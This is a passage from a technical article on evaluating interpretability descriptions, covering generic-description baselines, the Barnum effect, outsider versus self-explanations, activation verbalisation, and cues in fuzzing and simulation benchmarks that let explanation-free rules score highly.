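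The researchers conclude that such scores cannot certify that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. But this version was only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the random starting direction lets training determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length, and the encoder, which controls when each feature is active, could learn freely. When they fixed the encoder's weights at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 70%. The score was therefore much more sensitive to randomness in what activates a feature than to limits on how far its direction could move from a random start.

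## Would a generic description, or an outsider's, do as well?

Descriptions of other loan-screening models can mislead the simulator, which makes the real description look better by comparison. The generic-description baseline avoids this problem because it contains only statements that hold for most models of the same kind. If the real description scores no higher than the generic one, the simulator gained nothing from the real description's details about this particular target.

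### Descriptions that fit everyone

Psychologists met this problem in personality testing. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer described giving a personality test to his introductory psychology class, which had 39 students according to Colby College. A week later he gave each student a profile supposedly based on the test. All the profiles were identical, and Forer had taken most of the text from an astrology book sold at newsstands. One statement was that the reader is sociable at some times and reserved at others.

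The students rated the accuracy of their profiles from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, report an average of 4.3. Of the 39 students, 34 gave a rating of at least 4, and nobody gave one below 2. Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

Most of the statements were probably true of most of the students, who mistakenly took this as evidence that the test had revealed something about them in particular. Forer wrote that such statements have "universal validity" and compared them to the observation that an animal has two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and so can't distinguish one from another.

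An auditor can make the same mistake with "The model weighs income against debts and is cautious in borderline cases", which will seem to fit almost any loan-screening model. Scoring the description by how well a simulator predicts with it doesn't fully prevent this, because a statement that is true of nearly every target still raises the score if the simulator wasn't already applying it. In the loan example, the remark about refusing in doubtful cases raised the score even though it could have appeared in a description of almost any other loan-screening model.

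### Three ways to write a generic description

An analyst can write a generic description from general knowledge or from the behaviour of other targets. When the real description explains a single decision, the generic one can restate that decision.

To write a generic description from general knowledge, the analyst can use the same language model and instructions that produced the real description, but withhold the target's outputs. For the bank's model, the analyst would ask for a description of "how a language model that screens loan applications decides", in the same length and format as before. The result is roughly what the describer would have written without looking at the bank's model. Like the simulator, the describer has world knowledge, and some of the real description may have come from it.

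In the second method, the analyst collects real decisions from several other loan-screening models, takes the majority decision on each applicant and has the describer summarise these majority decisions. The summary describes the average target, and it can include habits that loan-screening models share but that neither the describer nor the simulator would have guessed. This baseline can be hard to beat, since Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' average behaviour predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own account did.

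For explanations of single decisions, *REV* (2022), by Hanjie Chen, Faeze Brahman and colleagues, uses a "vacuous rationale". This is a sentence that combines the question with the answer and gives no reason. If the question is where to hang a wet coat and the answer is "hook", the vacuous rationale is "You hang a wet coat on a hook". One trained model predicts the answer from this sentence alone, and another predicts it from this sentence and the real explanation together. The score for the explanation is

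REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

where y is the answer, r is the explanation and b is the vacuous rationale. This has the same form as the gain in bits, with the restatement in place of the empty prompt. Because b already contains the answer, an explanation earns little or no credit for giving the answer away. *REV* therefore deals with leakage by putting the leak into the baseline, whereas Hase and colleagues sorted the items by whether they leaked.

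| Generic text | What its author can use | What a gain over it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fits most models of the kind | General knowledge | The describer learned something useful from the target's outputs |
| Summary of the average target | Other models' decisions | The target differs from other models, and the description captures some of the difference |
| Restatement of one decision | That input and its answer | The explanation contains something beyond the answer |

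Whoever writes a generic description shouldn't have seen the target's outputs, or facts specific to the target may slip in. A single description may also be unusually good or badly worded, so it is better to write several and average their scores. Publishing the descriptions lets readers judge whether the baseline was fair.

The results of the shuffled test also give a rough guide to which descriptions are nearly generic. In the earlier comparison of five loan-screening models, the simulator averaged 77.5% when it used D's description to predict the other four models, and 75.3% when it used the description of the bank's model to predict the other four. D's description probably contains more that is true of loan-screening models in general.

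### What the two points are worth

The simulator matched the bank's model on 168 applications with the real description and 164 with the generic one. The real description raised agreement by 6 percentage points over the empty prompt, 2 more than the generic one did. An auditor could have gained the other 4 points by writing a paragraph about loan-screening models in general, without running the bank's model.

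The remaining 2 points may be luck. Suppose that 14 applications came out right only with the real description and 10 only with the generic one. If the two texts were equally good, McNemar's test gives a 54% chance of a split at least this uneven. Even the most favourable split, with four applications right only with the real description and none right only with the generic one, would give a 12.5% chance, so a difference of four matches cannot reach the 5% threshold.

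If the real advantage is 2 points and the two texts lead to different results on 12% of applications, as in the split of 14 and 10, the analyst would need about 2,350 applications for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage. The difference from a generic baseline is smaller than the difference from an empty prompt, so detecting it requires a larger test.

A high score for a generic description is also informative about the target. If a text about loan-screening models in general lets the simulator predict 82% of the bank model's decisions, the bank's model mostly behaves like other such models, at least on these applicants, which may be useful for an auditor to know.

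If the generic text scored higher than the real description, the analyst should suspect the specific rules in the real one. They may be false, or true but so prominent that the simulator applies them to applicants they don't cover.

### The same comparison with people

Researchers who simulate people make a similar comparison. They give a language model a profile of a person and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Here the person is the target and the profile is the description. A short list of demographic facts is a fairly generic profile because it would fit many other people equally well.

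In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built such simulations of Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters per person. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, and the researchers compared their answers with the simulated ones on 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular news article. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the two answers, divided by the scale's range, so being wrong by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the simulation ranks people on each outcome.

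| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No profile | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of additional answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over the demographic facts alone, which was not a significant difference. Without any profile, the model had already achieved 88% of the full profile's improvement over random answers. An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score.

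The full profile did noticeably better on correlation. A model can score well on accuracy by giving everyone the typical answer, but that doesn't help it predict who answered higher than whom, which is what correlation measures. A generic description can therefore match a real one on accuracy and do worse on correlation. Correlation needs a baseline too, since the model without a profile still reached 0.080. That may be because some studies showed different materials to different people, and the model saw the same materials as the person it was simulating.

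Interviews may add more than questionnaires. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study in which simulations based on interviews scored 0.83 on a large American social survey, while those based only on demographic facts scored 0.74. Each score is the simulation's accuracy divided by the consistency of people's own answers to the same questions two weeks apart. Peng and colleagues caution that it is hard to judge how well interview-based simulations perform without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

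Generic profiles did much worse than profiles of how people play the game being simulated. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups whose members decide how much money to put into a shared account. It scored how closely the simulated outcomes matched the real ones, where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is the match expected from another sample of people. Without profiles, the simulation scored −1.0. Three libraries of general-purpose personas scored between −8.7 and 18.6. Profiles that described only how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly scored 65.5, and profiles with every feature the researchers could identify scored 62.5.

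These scores are for groups of players, not individuals, but they suggest that a profile's content matters more than its length. A long description may beat a generic one because of a single sentence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, found something similar in survey data, where a fifth of the attributes in a profile carried about half the predictive information.

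### Do models' own explanations help?

Mayne and colleagues asked whether a language model explains its decisions better than an outsider would, but they first had to establish that its explanations help at all. They tested 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and used five language models as simulators. The questions came from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of a question and a similar follow-up.

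Except in the moral dilemmas, both questions in a pair describe real records from the dataset. This avoids impossible cases, for which a simulator's prediction means little. When the researchers applied an earlier method that edits one feature at a time, it produced an executive on a very low salary and a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

Explanations raised the average score for all 18 targets. Without them, the simulators correctly predicted between 63.8% and 74.6% of the answers. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the most helpful explanations removed about a third of the errors. Ranking the targets by how much their explanations helped gave broadly similar results across simulators.

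The normalised gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma model and the two smallest Qwen models made the predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%. The researchers also tested two targets on questions about social stereotypes and found small gains of 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

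Mayne and colleagues also report that 5% to 15% of explanations are "highly misleading", meaning that all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. But this count has no baseline, because it includes follow-ups that all five would have got wrong without the explanation, for instance where the target answers partly at random. Counting only explanations that turned correct predictions into wrong ones would give a better estimate of the harm.

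For three of the five simulators, all six Qwen 3 models also showed significant gains over the barer baseline described earlier, which contains only the follow-up question. But those gains include the benefit of seeing the original answer, so we can't tell from them whether the explanation needed to come from the target.

The researchers also gave simulators the Qwen models' private reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. The explanations produced larger gains, although they averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722. The amount of text in the prompt therefore doesn't explain the benefit, though a short generic text might still have provided some of it.

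### Replacing the explanation with an outsider's

Mayne and colleagues raise the main objection to their own result, which is that any plausible explanation might help, regardless of its source, by providing context or by anchoring the simulator to the target's original answer. To test this, they replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used only the top three targets from each family, to keep the replacements high in quality, and excluded simulators related to the models involved.

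The last column below shows the normalised gain from outsiders' explanations divided by the normalised gain from the target's own. Both gains are normalised by the same possible improvement over the baseline, so the ratio is also the share of the target's unnormalised gain that outsiders' explanations recover.

| Target family | Own explanation | Outsider's explanation | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
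| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Outsiders' explanations recovered 88% to 95% of the gain. The targets' own explanations were better in every family, and each difference was statistically significant, but they improved accuracy by only about half a point to just over one point more. With all 18 targets included, outsiders' explanations recovered 84% to 97% of the gain.

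The share recovered by an outsider's explanation was sometimes lower for particular pairs of models. It ranged from 72% to 90% when the researchers exchanged explanations between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at four levels of reasoning effort. The lowest figure came from GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. The advantage of a model's own explanation also varied by subject, from 4.6 percentage points of normalised gain on breast cancer to 0.9 on the moral dilemmas.

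One case shows how the target's own explanation can help simulators predict its answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised that the employee had joined recently, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. In the follow-up question, the employee had more education and had been there longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five simulators predicted the target's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

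Mayne and colleagues interpret the small but consistent advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. In a summary of the paper, the researchers suggest that a model might be able to inspect its own reasoning, or might have learned facts about its own behaviour during training. Some models could also have drawn on the reasoning they wrote before answering, but the Gemma models don't write any, and their own explanations still did better.

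The experiment doesn't rule out that an outsider could match the target. The outside models were explaining their own answers, which happened to be the same as the target's. They hadn't seen the target's other decisions, and nobody had asked them to describe the target. An analyst who had read a hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions about employees might have noticed how much weight it gives to time in the job. To support its conclusion that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs, the paper would need to compare those explanations with descriptions from such an analyst.

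### Why an outsider's explanation is not generic

Each of the outsiders' explanations behind the 88% to 95% was about the particular patient or employee in the question and identified the features that made a language model answer yes or no. Those scores therefore don't show how well a generic description would do. A generic text for the heart disease questions might list age, chest pain and test results as the main influences on models' answers. It would be identical for all 1,000 pairs, so the simulator couldn't learn from it that age was decisive for one patient and chest pain for another.

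| Text in the simulator's prompt | Specific to this input? | Specific to this target? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic description | No | No |
| Restatement of the question and answer | Yes | Only in the answer |
| Outsider's explanation of the same answer | Yes | Only in the answer |
| Target's own explanation | Yes | Yes |

Mayne and colleagues measured the difference between the bottom two rows, which estimates what the target's own account adds. They didn't run the top two rows, so we don't know how much of the outsiders' share of the gain a single paragraph about each dataset would have produced. If such a paragraph produced most of the gain, the simulators mainly needed to know how language models approach these questions. If it produced little, they needed to know which facts matter in each case, which most capable models can apparently tell them.

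The restatement would be useful here because the simulators too often expected the target to change its answer. A text that repeats the answer with some conviction could make them expect this less often, even if it gives no reason for the answer. Swapping the target's explanation for an outsider's can't isolate this effect, because both explanations defend the same answer.

Similarly, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, swapping in another model's reasoning produced most of the gain. A large gain over an empty prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model knows how it decides.

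### Descriptions decoded from activations

An outsider sees only the target model's inputs and outputs, so researchers have looked for descriptions that draw directly on its activations. In activation verbalisation, a second language model, the verbaliser, receives the target's activations in place of ordinary text and answers questions about them. Researchers hope its answers will reveal the target's knowledge or what it is doing. But the verbaliser has knowledge of its own, and the activations may simply contain the text the target was reading.

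Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with a baseline that doesn't use the target's activations. They used facts such as a country's currency or the sport an athlete plays. In the verbalisation runs, the target read a text that mentioned a country such as the United States, and the verbaliser had to name the currency from the target's activations. In the baseline, an ordinary copy of the same language model read the text and the question, then answered.

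They tried two methods. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the activations of all the tokens at once. Patchscopes usually needs no training and inserts the activation of a single token into the verbaliser. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

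Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average. Patchscopes scored lowest, even though it had one attempt at each question per layer of the verbaliser and a question counted as correct if any attempt was right. LIT beat the baseline on some kinds of fact. With Llama, it was significantly better on athletes' sports and positions, but significantly worse on which country a food comes from.

The target and the verbaliser were copies of the same model, so both had probably learned that the United States uses the dollar. An answer of "dollar" could have come from the target's activations or from the verbaliser's own weights, and the score would be the same. The result therefore shows only that these questions can't establish whether verbalisation works, not that it fails.

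The researchers then checked whether the activations contain enough of the input text for a verbaliser to answer from that text alone. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from activations and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the reconstruction used the activations of every token, this copy did about as well as LIT on most kinds of fact. A verbaliser could therefore score well by recovering what the target had read and then answering from its own knowledge.

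To test whether the verbaliser's answers came from the target or from the verbaliser's own training, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people, which the verbaliser had never seen. In one version of the data, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes fitted the associations of their name. In a second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third, they used made-up attributes. LIT named the correct country for 72% of the people when the attributes fitted the names, 3% when they were shuffled and none when they were made up.

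A model that had only the text, and no information about these people, reached 36% on the question where LIT reached 72%, presumably by guessing from the names. The 72% alone therefore does not prove that LIT can read the target's knowledge. When the target had learned shuffled attributes, the verbaliser's answers agreed better with the original attributes than with the shuffled ones. It was giving the stereotype that went with each name, much as a Barnum profile gives what is true of most people.

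The researchers also tried the reverse, with a verbaliser that had learned the made-up facts and a target that hadn't. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, because the target didn't contain the facts. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most about ten possible values, so the lowest score could be little more than guessing, but the highest suggests that the verbaliser was reporting its own knowledge as the target's.

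These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly short factual questions, so larger verbalisers or other tasks may give different results. Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalisers on questions that the verbaliser and the target model answer differently when given the same text. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, it has probably used information that it didn't already have.

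## Can the test items give the answer away?

The baselines so far remove or replace the description and leave the test items unchanged. But the way an analyst chooses and constructs the items can also give the answers away.

Suppose the analyst in the loan example made 80 of the 200 held-out applications by editing the employment history of real applicants, in order to include some unusual cases. The bank's model refuses 60 of these 80 and approves 104 of the 120 unedited applications. A rule that predicts refusal for every edited application and approval for the rest would match 164 decisions, or 82%. The simulator matched that many only when it was given the generic description, but this rule uses only a list of which applications were edited.

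An explanation-free rule predicts from how a test item was built, without using the description or the text. A prior-only run can fail to reveal that the test items give the answer away, because a simulator without a description may not detect which applications were edited.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found rules that don't use the explanation but still outscore language models on public tests of neuron and feature descriptions. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its code is not yet public. This Chen was not involved in the StrategyQA study by Chen and colleagues.

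### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring, the token-by-token method for neurons described earlier. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, and GPT-4 described each neuron from the 20 texts that activated it most, according to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). To score a description, Bills's team pooled the tokens from all the evaluation texts and calculated a single correlation.

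Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain little activity to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore also used "top-and-random" sets, which combine texts that strongly activate the neuron with randomly chosen ones. Most descriptions scored poorly, but those for more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper alternatives to simulation. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. One example in their prompts describes a feature that responds to the "tight end" position in American football. In detection, the scorer sees a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and should answer that it activates the feature. In fuzzing, the same sentence has marks around "tight end",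 and the scorer should accept them. Another sentence, about coaches, has marks around "about" and "men", and the scorer should reject them.

The two scores can differ. One feature of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because its description identified the right kind of verb but was too vague about the sentences in which that verb activated the feature.

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature descriptions, reports fuzzing results as balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating examples that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating examples that it rejects. A scorer that accepts everything gets 0.5, whatever the mix of examples.

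The software that builds a fuzzing test also has to choose which wrong tokens to mark. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, described a version in 2024 that picked non-activating tokens at random and marked as many as the average example had. Scorers were very bad at recognising these wrongly marked examples, and EleutherAI suspected the task was too hard for them.

### The position and number of the marks

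Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 activating examples and five non-activating ones. The scorers, nearly all Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama-3.1-70B, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, compared with 0.979 for the rule "yes if the centre token is marked".

The rule works because the software cuts a 17-token window around the feature's strongest activation, so the ninth token is the most active in 91.3% of activating examples. The software then marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, which nearly always includes the ninth. For non-activating examples, it marks random positions but resets the random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every such example of a feature. These marks are hardly ever on the ninth token.

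The stored runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the current code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the real seed was different, the non-activating examples had their marks elsewhere. With an average of 3.6 marks scattered over 17 tokens, the centre token would have a mark about a fifth of the time. Chen calculates that the rule would then reach 0.880, still above 0.838. But it would beat the stored scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a significant advantage.

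The number of marks is firmer evidence, since it doesn't depend on the seed. Neuronpedia says that non-activating examples have the same proportion of tokens marked as activating ones. In Chen's reconstruction, non-activating examples average 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9. The software sets the number of marks in non-activating examples by counting every active token in the activating ones, including weakly active tokens that it doesn't mark there. Answering yes whenever an example's number of marks differs from that of the non-activating examples scores 0.969.

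Test items made with other software contain different cues. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma-2-2B use windows of 127 tokens in which the peak can fall anywhere, so checking the centre no longer helps much, but counting the marks does. Chen also built examples with delphi, EleutherAI's current software. By default it no longer centres the windows, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating example.

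| Fuzzing examples | Rule for answering yes | Rule | Stored scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | Centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | Number of marks differs from non-activating examples | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | Centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | Number of marks differs | 0.981 | 0.794 |
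| Delphi, 50 features | 25th token has no mark | 0.978 | None |
| Delphi, 50 features | Number of marks differs | 0.944 | None |

The Gemma figures come from only 27 runs. A fourth pipeline, the benchmark SAEBench, also centres its windows on the peak, but it uses detection and shows unmarked text, so these rules can't be applied to it.

Delphi also uses the same seed to select the examples for writing a description and the examples for testing it, so the describer has already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test examples. A description could score higher by fitting those 10 unusually well.

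Centred windows make simulation easier too. On the GPT-2 features, predicting 1 for every centre token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. If only centre tokens are ever active, the correlation is

r = √((1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²))

where π is the share of all tokens that are centre tokens, and κ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. Take 20 windows with equally strong peaks and five with no activity. Then π is 1/17 and κ is 0.5, so the prediction scores 0.89 without any information about what the feature responds to. Real features give lower figures because their peaks vary in strength and some neighbouring tokens are active as well.

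### The most that the marks can reveal

Chen also states an upper limit for any rule that uses only the marks:

BA ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

BA is balanced accuracy. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks in activating and non-activating examples. For each possible pattern of marks, an analyst finds the absolute difference between its frequencies in the two groups, then adds up these differences and halves the sum. TV is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they have no pattern in common.

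An invented case with only the number of marks shows how the limit works:

| Number of marks | Activating examples | Non-activating examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 4 | 20% | 70% | 50 points |

The differences add up to 100 points, so TV is 0.5 and the limit is 0.75. The best rule based on the number of marks accepts examples with one or two marks, which are more common among the activating examples. It accepts 80% of the activating examples and rejects 70% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.75. If both groups had the same distribution of marks, every such rule would score 0.5 on average.

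By the same formula, a rule can reach 0.979 only if TV is at least 0.958, so the two groups have almost no patterns in common on the rebuilt marks.

### The order of the passages

OpenAI's published data have no marks, but the order of the passages is another cue. For each neuron, the release lists the five passages that activate it most, followed by a random selection. Chen sampled 400 neurons and predicted activity on every token of the first five passages and none on the rest. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions, and they beat GPT-4's on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, so its score is somewhat inflated.

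GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it can't have used this cue. The rule works because the correlation pools tokens across passages. Take two passages of four tokens, one with activations 0, 4, 0, 0 and the other with none. A simulator that predicts 1 throughout the first passage and 0 throughout the second gets a correlation of 0.38, even though its predictions don't indicate which token in the first passage is active.

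Chen splits the pooled correlation r into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first term is the within-sequence part, in which r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average from both. The second term is the between-sequence part, in which r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages, weighted by length. The square of η is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂ is the equivalent of η for the predictions. In the two-passage example, r_w contributes nothing and r_b and η̂ are both 1, so the score of 0.38 equals η.

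A prediction that is constant within each passage cannot score above η. Chen computed this ceiling for the 400 neurons and ran Llama-3.1-8B and Jev as simulators with GPT-4's descriptions. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| True average of each passage (η) | 0.288 |
| Activity on the first five passages | 0.227 |
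| Jev | 0.197 |
| GPT-4, as published | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.125 |
| Jev with shuffled descriptions | 0.017 |

Jev's lead over GPT-4 is 0.037, of which 0.027 lies between passages and 0.010 within them. Jev had no detectable lead on rank correlation. It therefore seems better mainly at judging which passages activate a neuron. That is a real skill, since a simulator can use the description to recognise passages on the right subject, and Jev's score collapsed when Chen shuffled the descriptions. But OpenAI's method requires predictions for each token, and the pooled correlation alone can't show that a simulator does this well. OpenAI's data have also been public since 2023, so Jev may have been trained on them.

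### Did the scorers use the cues?

A cue in the data is a problem even if no scorer has noticed it, because nobody can tell from a score of 0.838 whether the description was needed. Chen found no sign that the scorers followed the cue, the centre token. A scorer that did so consistently would have reached 0.979.

The best evidence comes from the examples where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, but the first 50 features included only 16 of these per scorer. Eleven were activating examples without a mark at the centre, and the three language models accepted nine, nine and ten of them. The other five were non-activating examples with a mark at the centre, and all three models rejected every one. Sixteen examples are too few to rule out some influence from the position of the mark.

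The number of marks is harder to rule out as a cue. Scorers did better on features where the counting rule also did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They may have used the extra marks, or features with few, sharp activations may be easier both for the rule and for a scorer that ignores the number of marks.

Paulo and colleagues' results offer some reassurance. When they gave their scorer random descriptions, its median fuzzing score was 0.51, close to chance. If their examples had similar cues and the scorer had relied on them, it should have scored higher, even with random descriptions.

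A model trained on such examples is more likely to pick up their regularities. Chen trained a small text encoder on Neuronpedia's examples for 360 features to predict which tokens are active. It scored 0.526 on features that were not in its training data. The same encoder trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On text without the position cue, the encoder trained with descriptions scored only 0.193. Chen's pre-specified test for a shortcut did not detect one, because the encoder trained with descriptions kept only 12% of its score when given a blank description. That encoder was never trained on blank descriptions, so the one trained without descriptions is the fairer comparison.

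### Windows cut at random

To remove the position cue, Chen first joined stored examples into passages of four. The cue remained, because the peaks now fell at the centres of the four pieces. Predicting activity at those centres scored 0.496, slightly higher than Jev's 0.476.

Chen then took fresh text from the web, computed the activations of 49 of the GPT-2 features, and cut windows of 64 tokens so that the peak activation was equally likely to fall anywhere in the window. Most features had five activating windows and five random ones. The best single position for all features, chosen with hindsight, now scored 0.015.

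| Prediction | Neuronpedia's examples | Randomly cut windows |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the centre token | 0.720 | 0.003 |
| Jev with the real description | 0.478 | 0.331 |
| Jev with a shuffled description | About 0.03 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the real description | 0.386 | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with a shuffled description | Not given | 0.019 |

On the new windows, both models clearly used the descriptions. For Jev, 0.285 of the 0.331 came from within the windows, so it was finding the right tokens and not just the right passages. Llama's result is weaker, because its score could not be distinguished from the 0.171 obtained by using the true activations to choose the best position separately for each feature. Not all models of Jev's type can use descriptions, since two open ones did no better with real descriptions than with shuffled ones on OpenAI's neurons.

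Jev scored below the centre rule on Neuronpedia's examples, but its near-zero score with shuffled descriptions shows that it was using the real ones there too. A scorer can therefore use the description and still score lower than a rule that doesn't. When this happens, the score alone isn't enough evidence that the scorer used the description, and a run with shuffled descriptions is needed to show it.

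Repeating this requires including the special token that opens a text when computing activations. Chen's recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.98 with Neuronpedia's when the token was included, but only 0.08 when it was left out.

### Do the feature rankings change?

Researchers often use these scores to pick out the most interpretable features, so a cue that changed the order of the scores would do more harm than one that raised them all equally. Chen compared Jev's scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's examples and on clean windows. Scores were lower on the clean windows for 44 of the features, but the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.73. The scores on Neuronpedia's examples also correlated with the centre rule's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.51. Chen had decided beforehand to report harm only if the second correlation was higher than the first, and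 it was not.

The cue could still harm the ranking. In simulations with invented rankings, Chen's test usually detected harm only when the cue had a weight of at least 0.6 in the score, so it could miss a smaller effect. The fall in scores also can't be attributed to the cue alone, because the new windows are almost four times as long and include a larger share of non-activating text.

Rankings can also be unstable without any such cue. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared scores after changing the text sample, the describer or the wording of the description. For simulation and detection, the ten best features from each of two random draws of examples overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. In simulation scores for the small model Pythia-160M, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. Fuzzing scores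 were unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed.

### Reporting the best explanation-free rule

Chen proposes publishing, beside every scorer's result, the score that the best rule that doesn't use the description gets on the same items. For Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs, the rule's 0.979 would appear next to the scorer's 0.838. A scorer's result counts as evidence about the description only if it is higher than the rule's score and falls to that score or below when the description is shuffled. The analyst should choose the candidate rules in advance, since a search through enough positions and counts will find one that works by luck.

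It is better still to remove the cues, but Chen has done this for only one of them:

| Cue | Proposed fix | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | Cut windows at random positions | Built and tested |
| Position and number of marks | Give each non-activating example the marks of a random activating one | Derived from the formula, not built |
| Activity concentrated in certain passages | Report the within-sequence part separately | Calculated, but the cue remains in the data |

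With the second fix, if an activating example has marks on its ninth and tenth tokens, a non-activating example of the same length would get marks in the same positions. TV would then be zero, and any rule based only on the marks would score 0.5 on average.

A scorer without a description could still do better than that by reading the text. Marks on "tight end" look deliberate, while marks on "about" and "men" look random, whatever the feature responds to. Explanation-free rules can't detect this because they don't use the words, so the analyst also needs to run the scorer on the marked text without the description.

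## When is a small gain the fault of the test?

In the loan example, the simulator correctly predicted the bank's model on only four more applications with the real description than with the generic one. This may be because the description contains little that is specific to the bank's model. But an accurate, specific description can also produce a small gain if the simulator would have made the same predictions anyway, if it doesn't use the description, or if few of the test applications involve the behaviour described. With a sample of 200, chance can also hide a real difference.

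For yes-or-no outputs, a short formula separates most of these causes. Let *q* be the share of test items on which the description implies a different prediction from the one the simulator makes without it. The simulator follows the description on a share *u* of those items. Where it does, the target behaves as described in a share *a* of cases. Following the description corrects a wrong prediction if the description is right about that item and spoils a correct one if it is wrong. If the simulator's other predictions stay the same, then

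gain = *q* × *u* × (2*a* − 1)

Very different situations can produce the same gain:

| Situation | *q* | *u* | *a* | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few items involve the behaviour | 6% | 75% | 100% | 4.5 |
| The simulator rarely follows the description | 30% | 15% | 100% | 4.5 |
| The description is often wrong | 30% | 75% | 60% | 4.5 |

Only *a* measures how well the description fits the target. If the description is an explicit rule, such as "refuses anyone with less than a year in their current job", a short program can apply it to every profile. The analyst can then count the applications on which the rule differs from the simulator's prediction without the description, and how often the bank's model matches the rule on those applications. To get *u*, the analyst compares these counts with the simulator's predictions when it is given the description.

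### When the target behaves as expected

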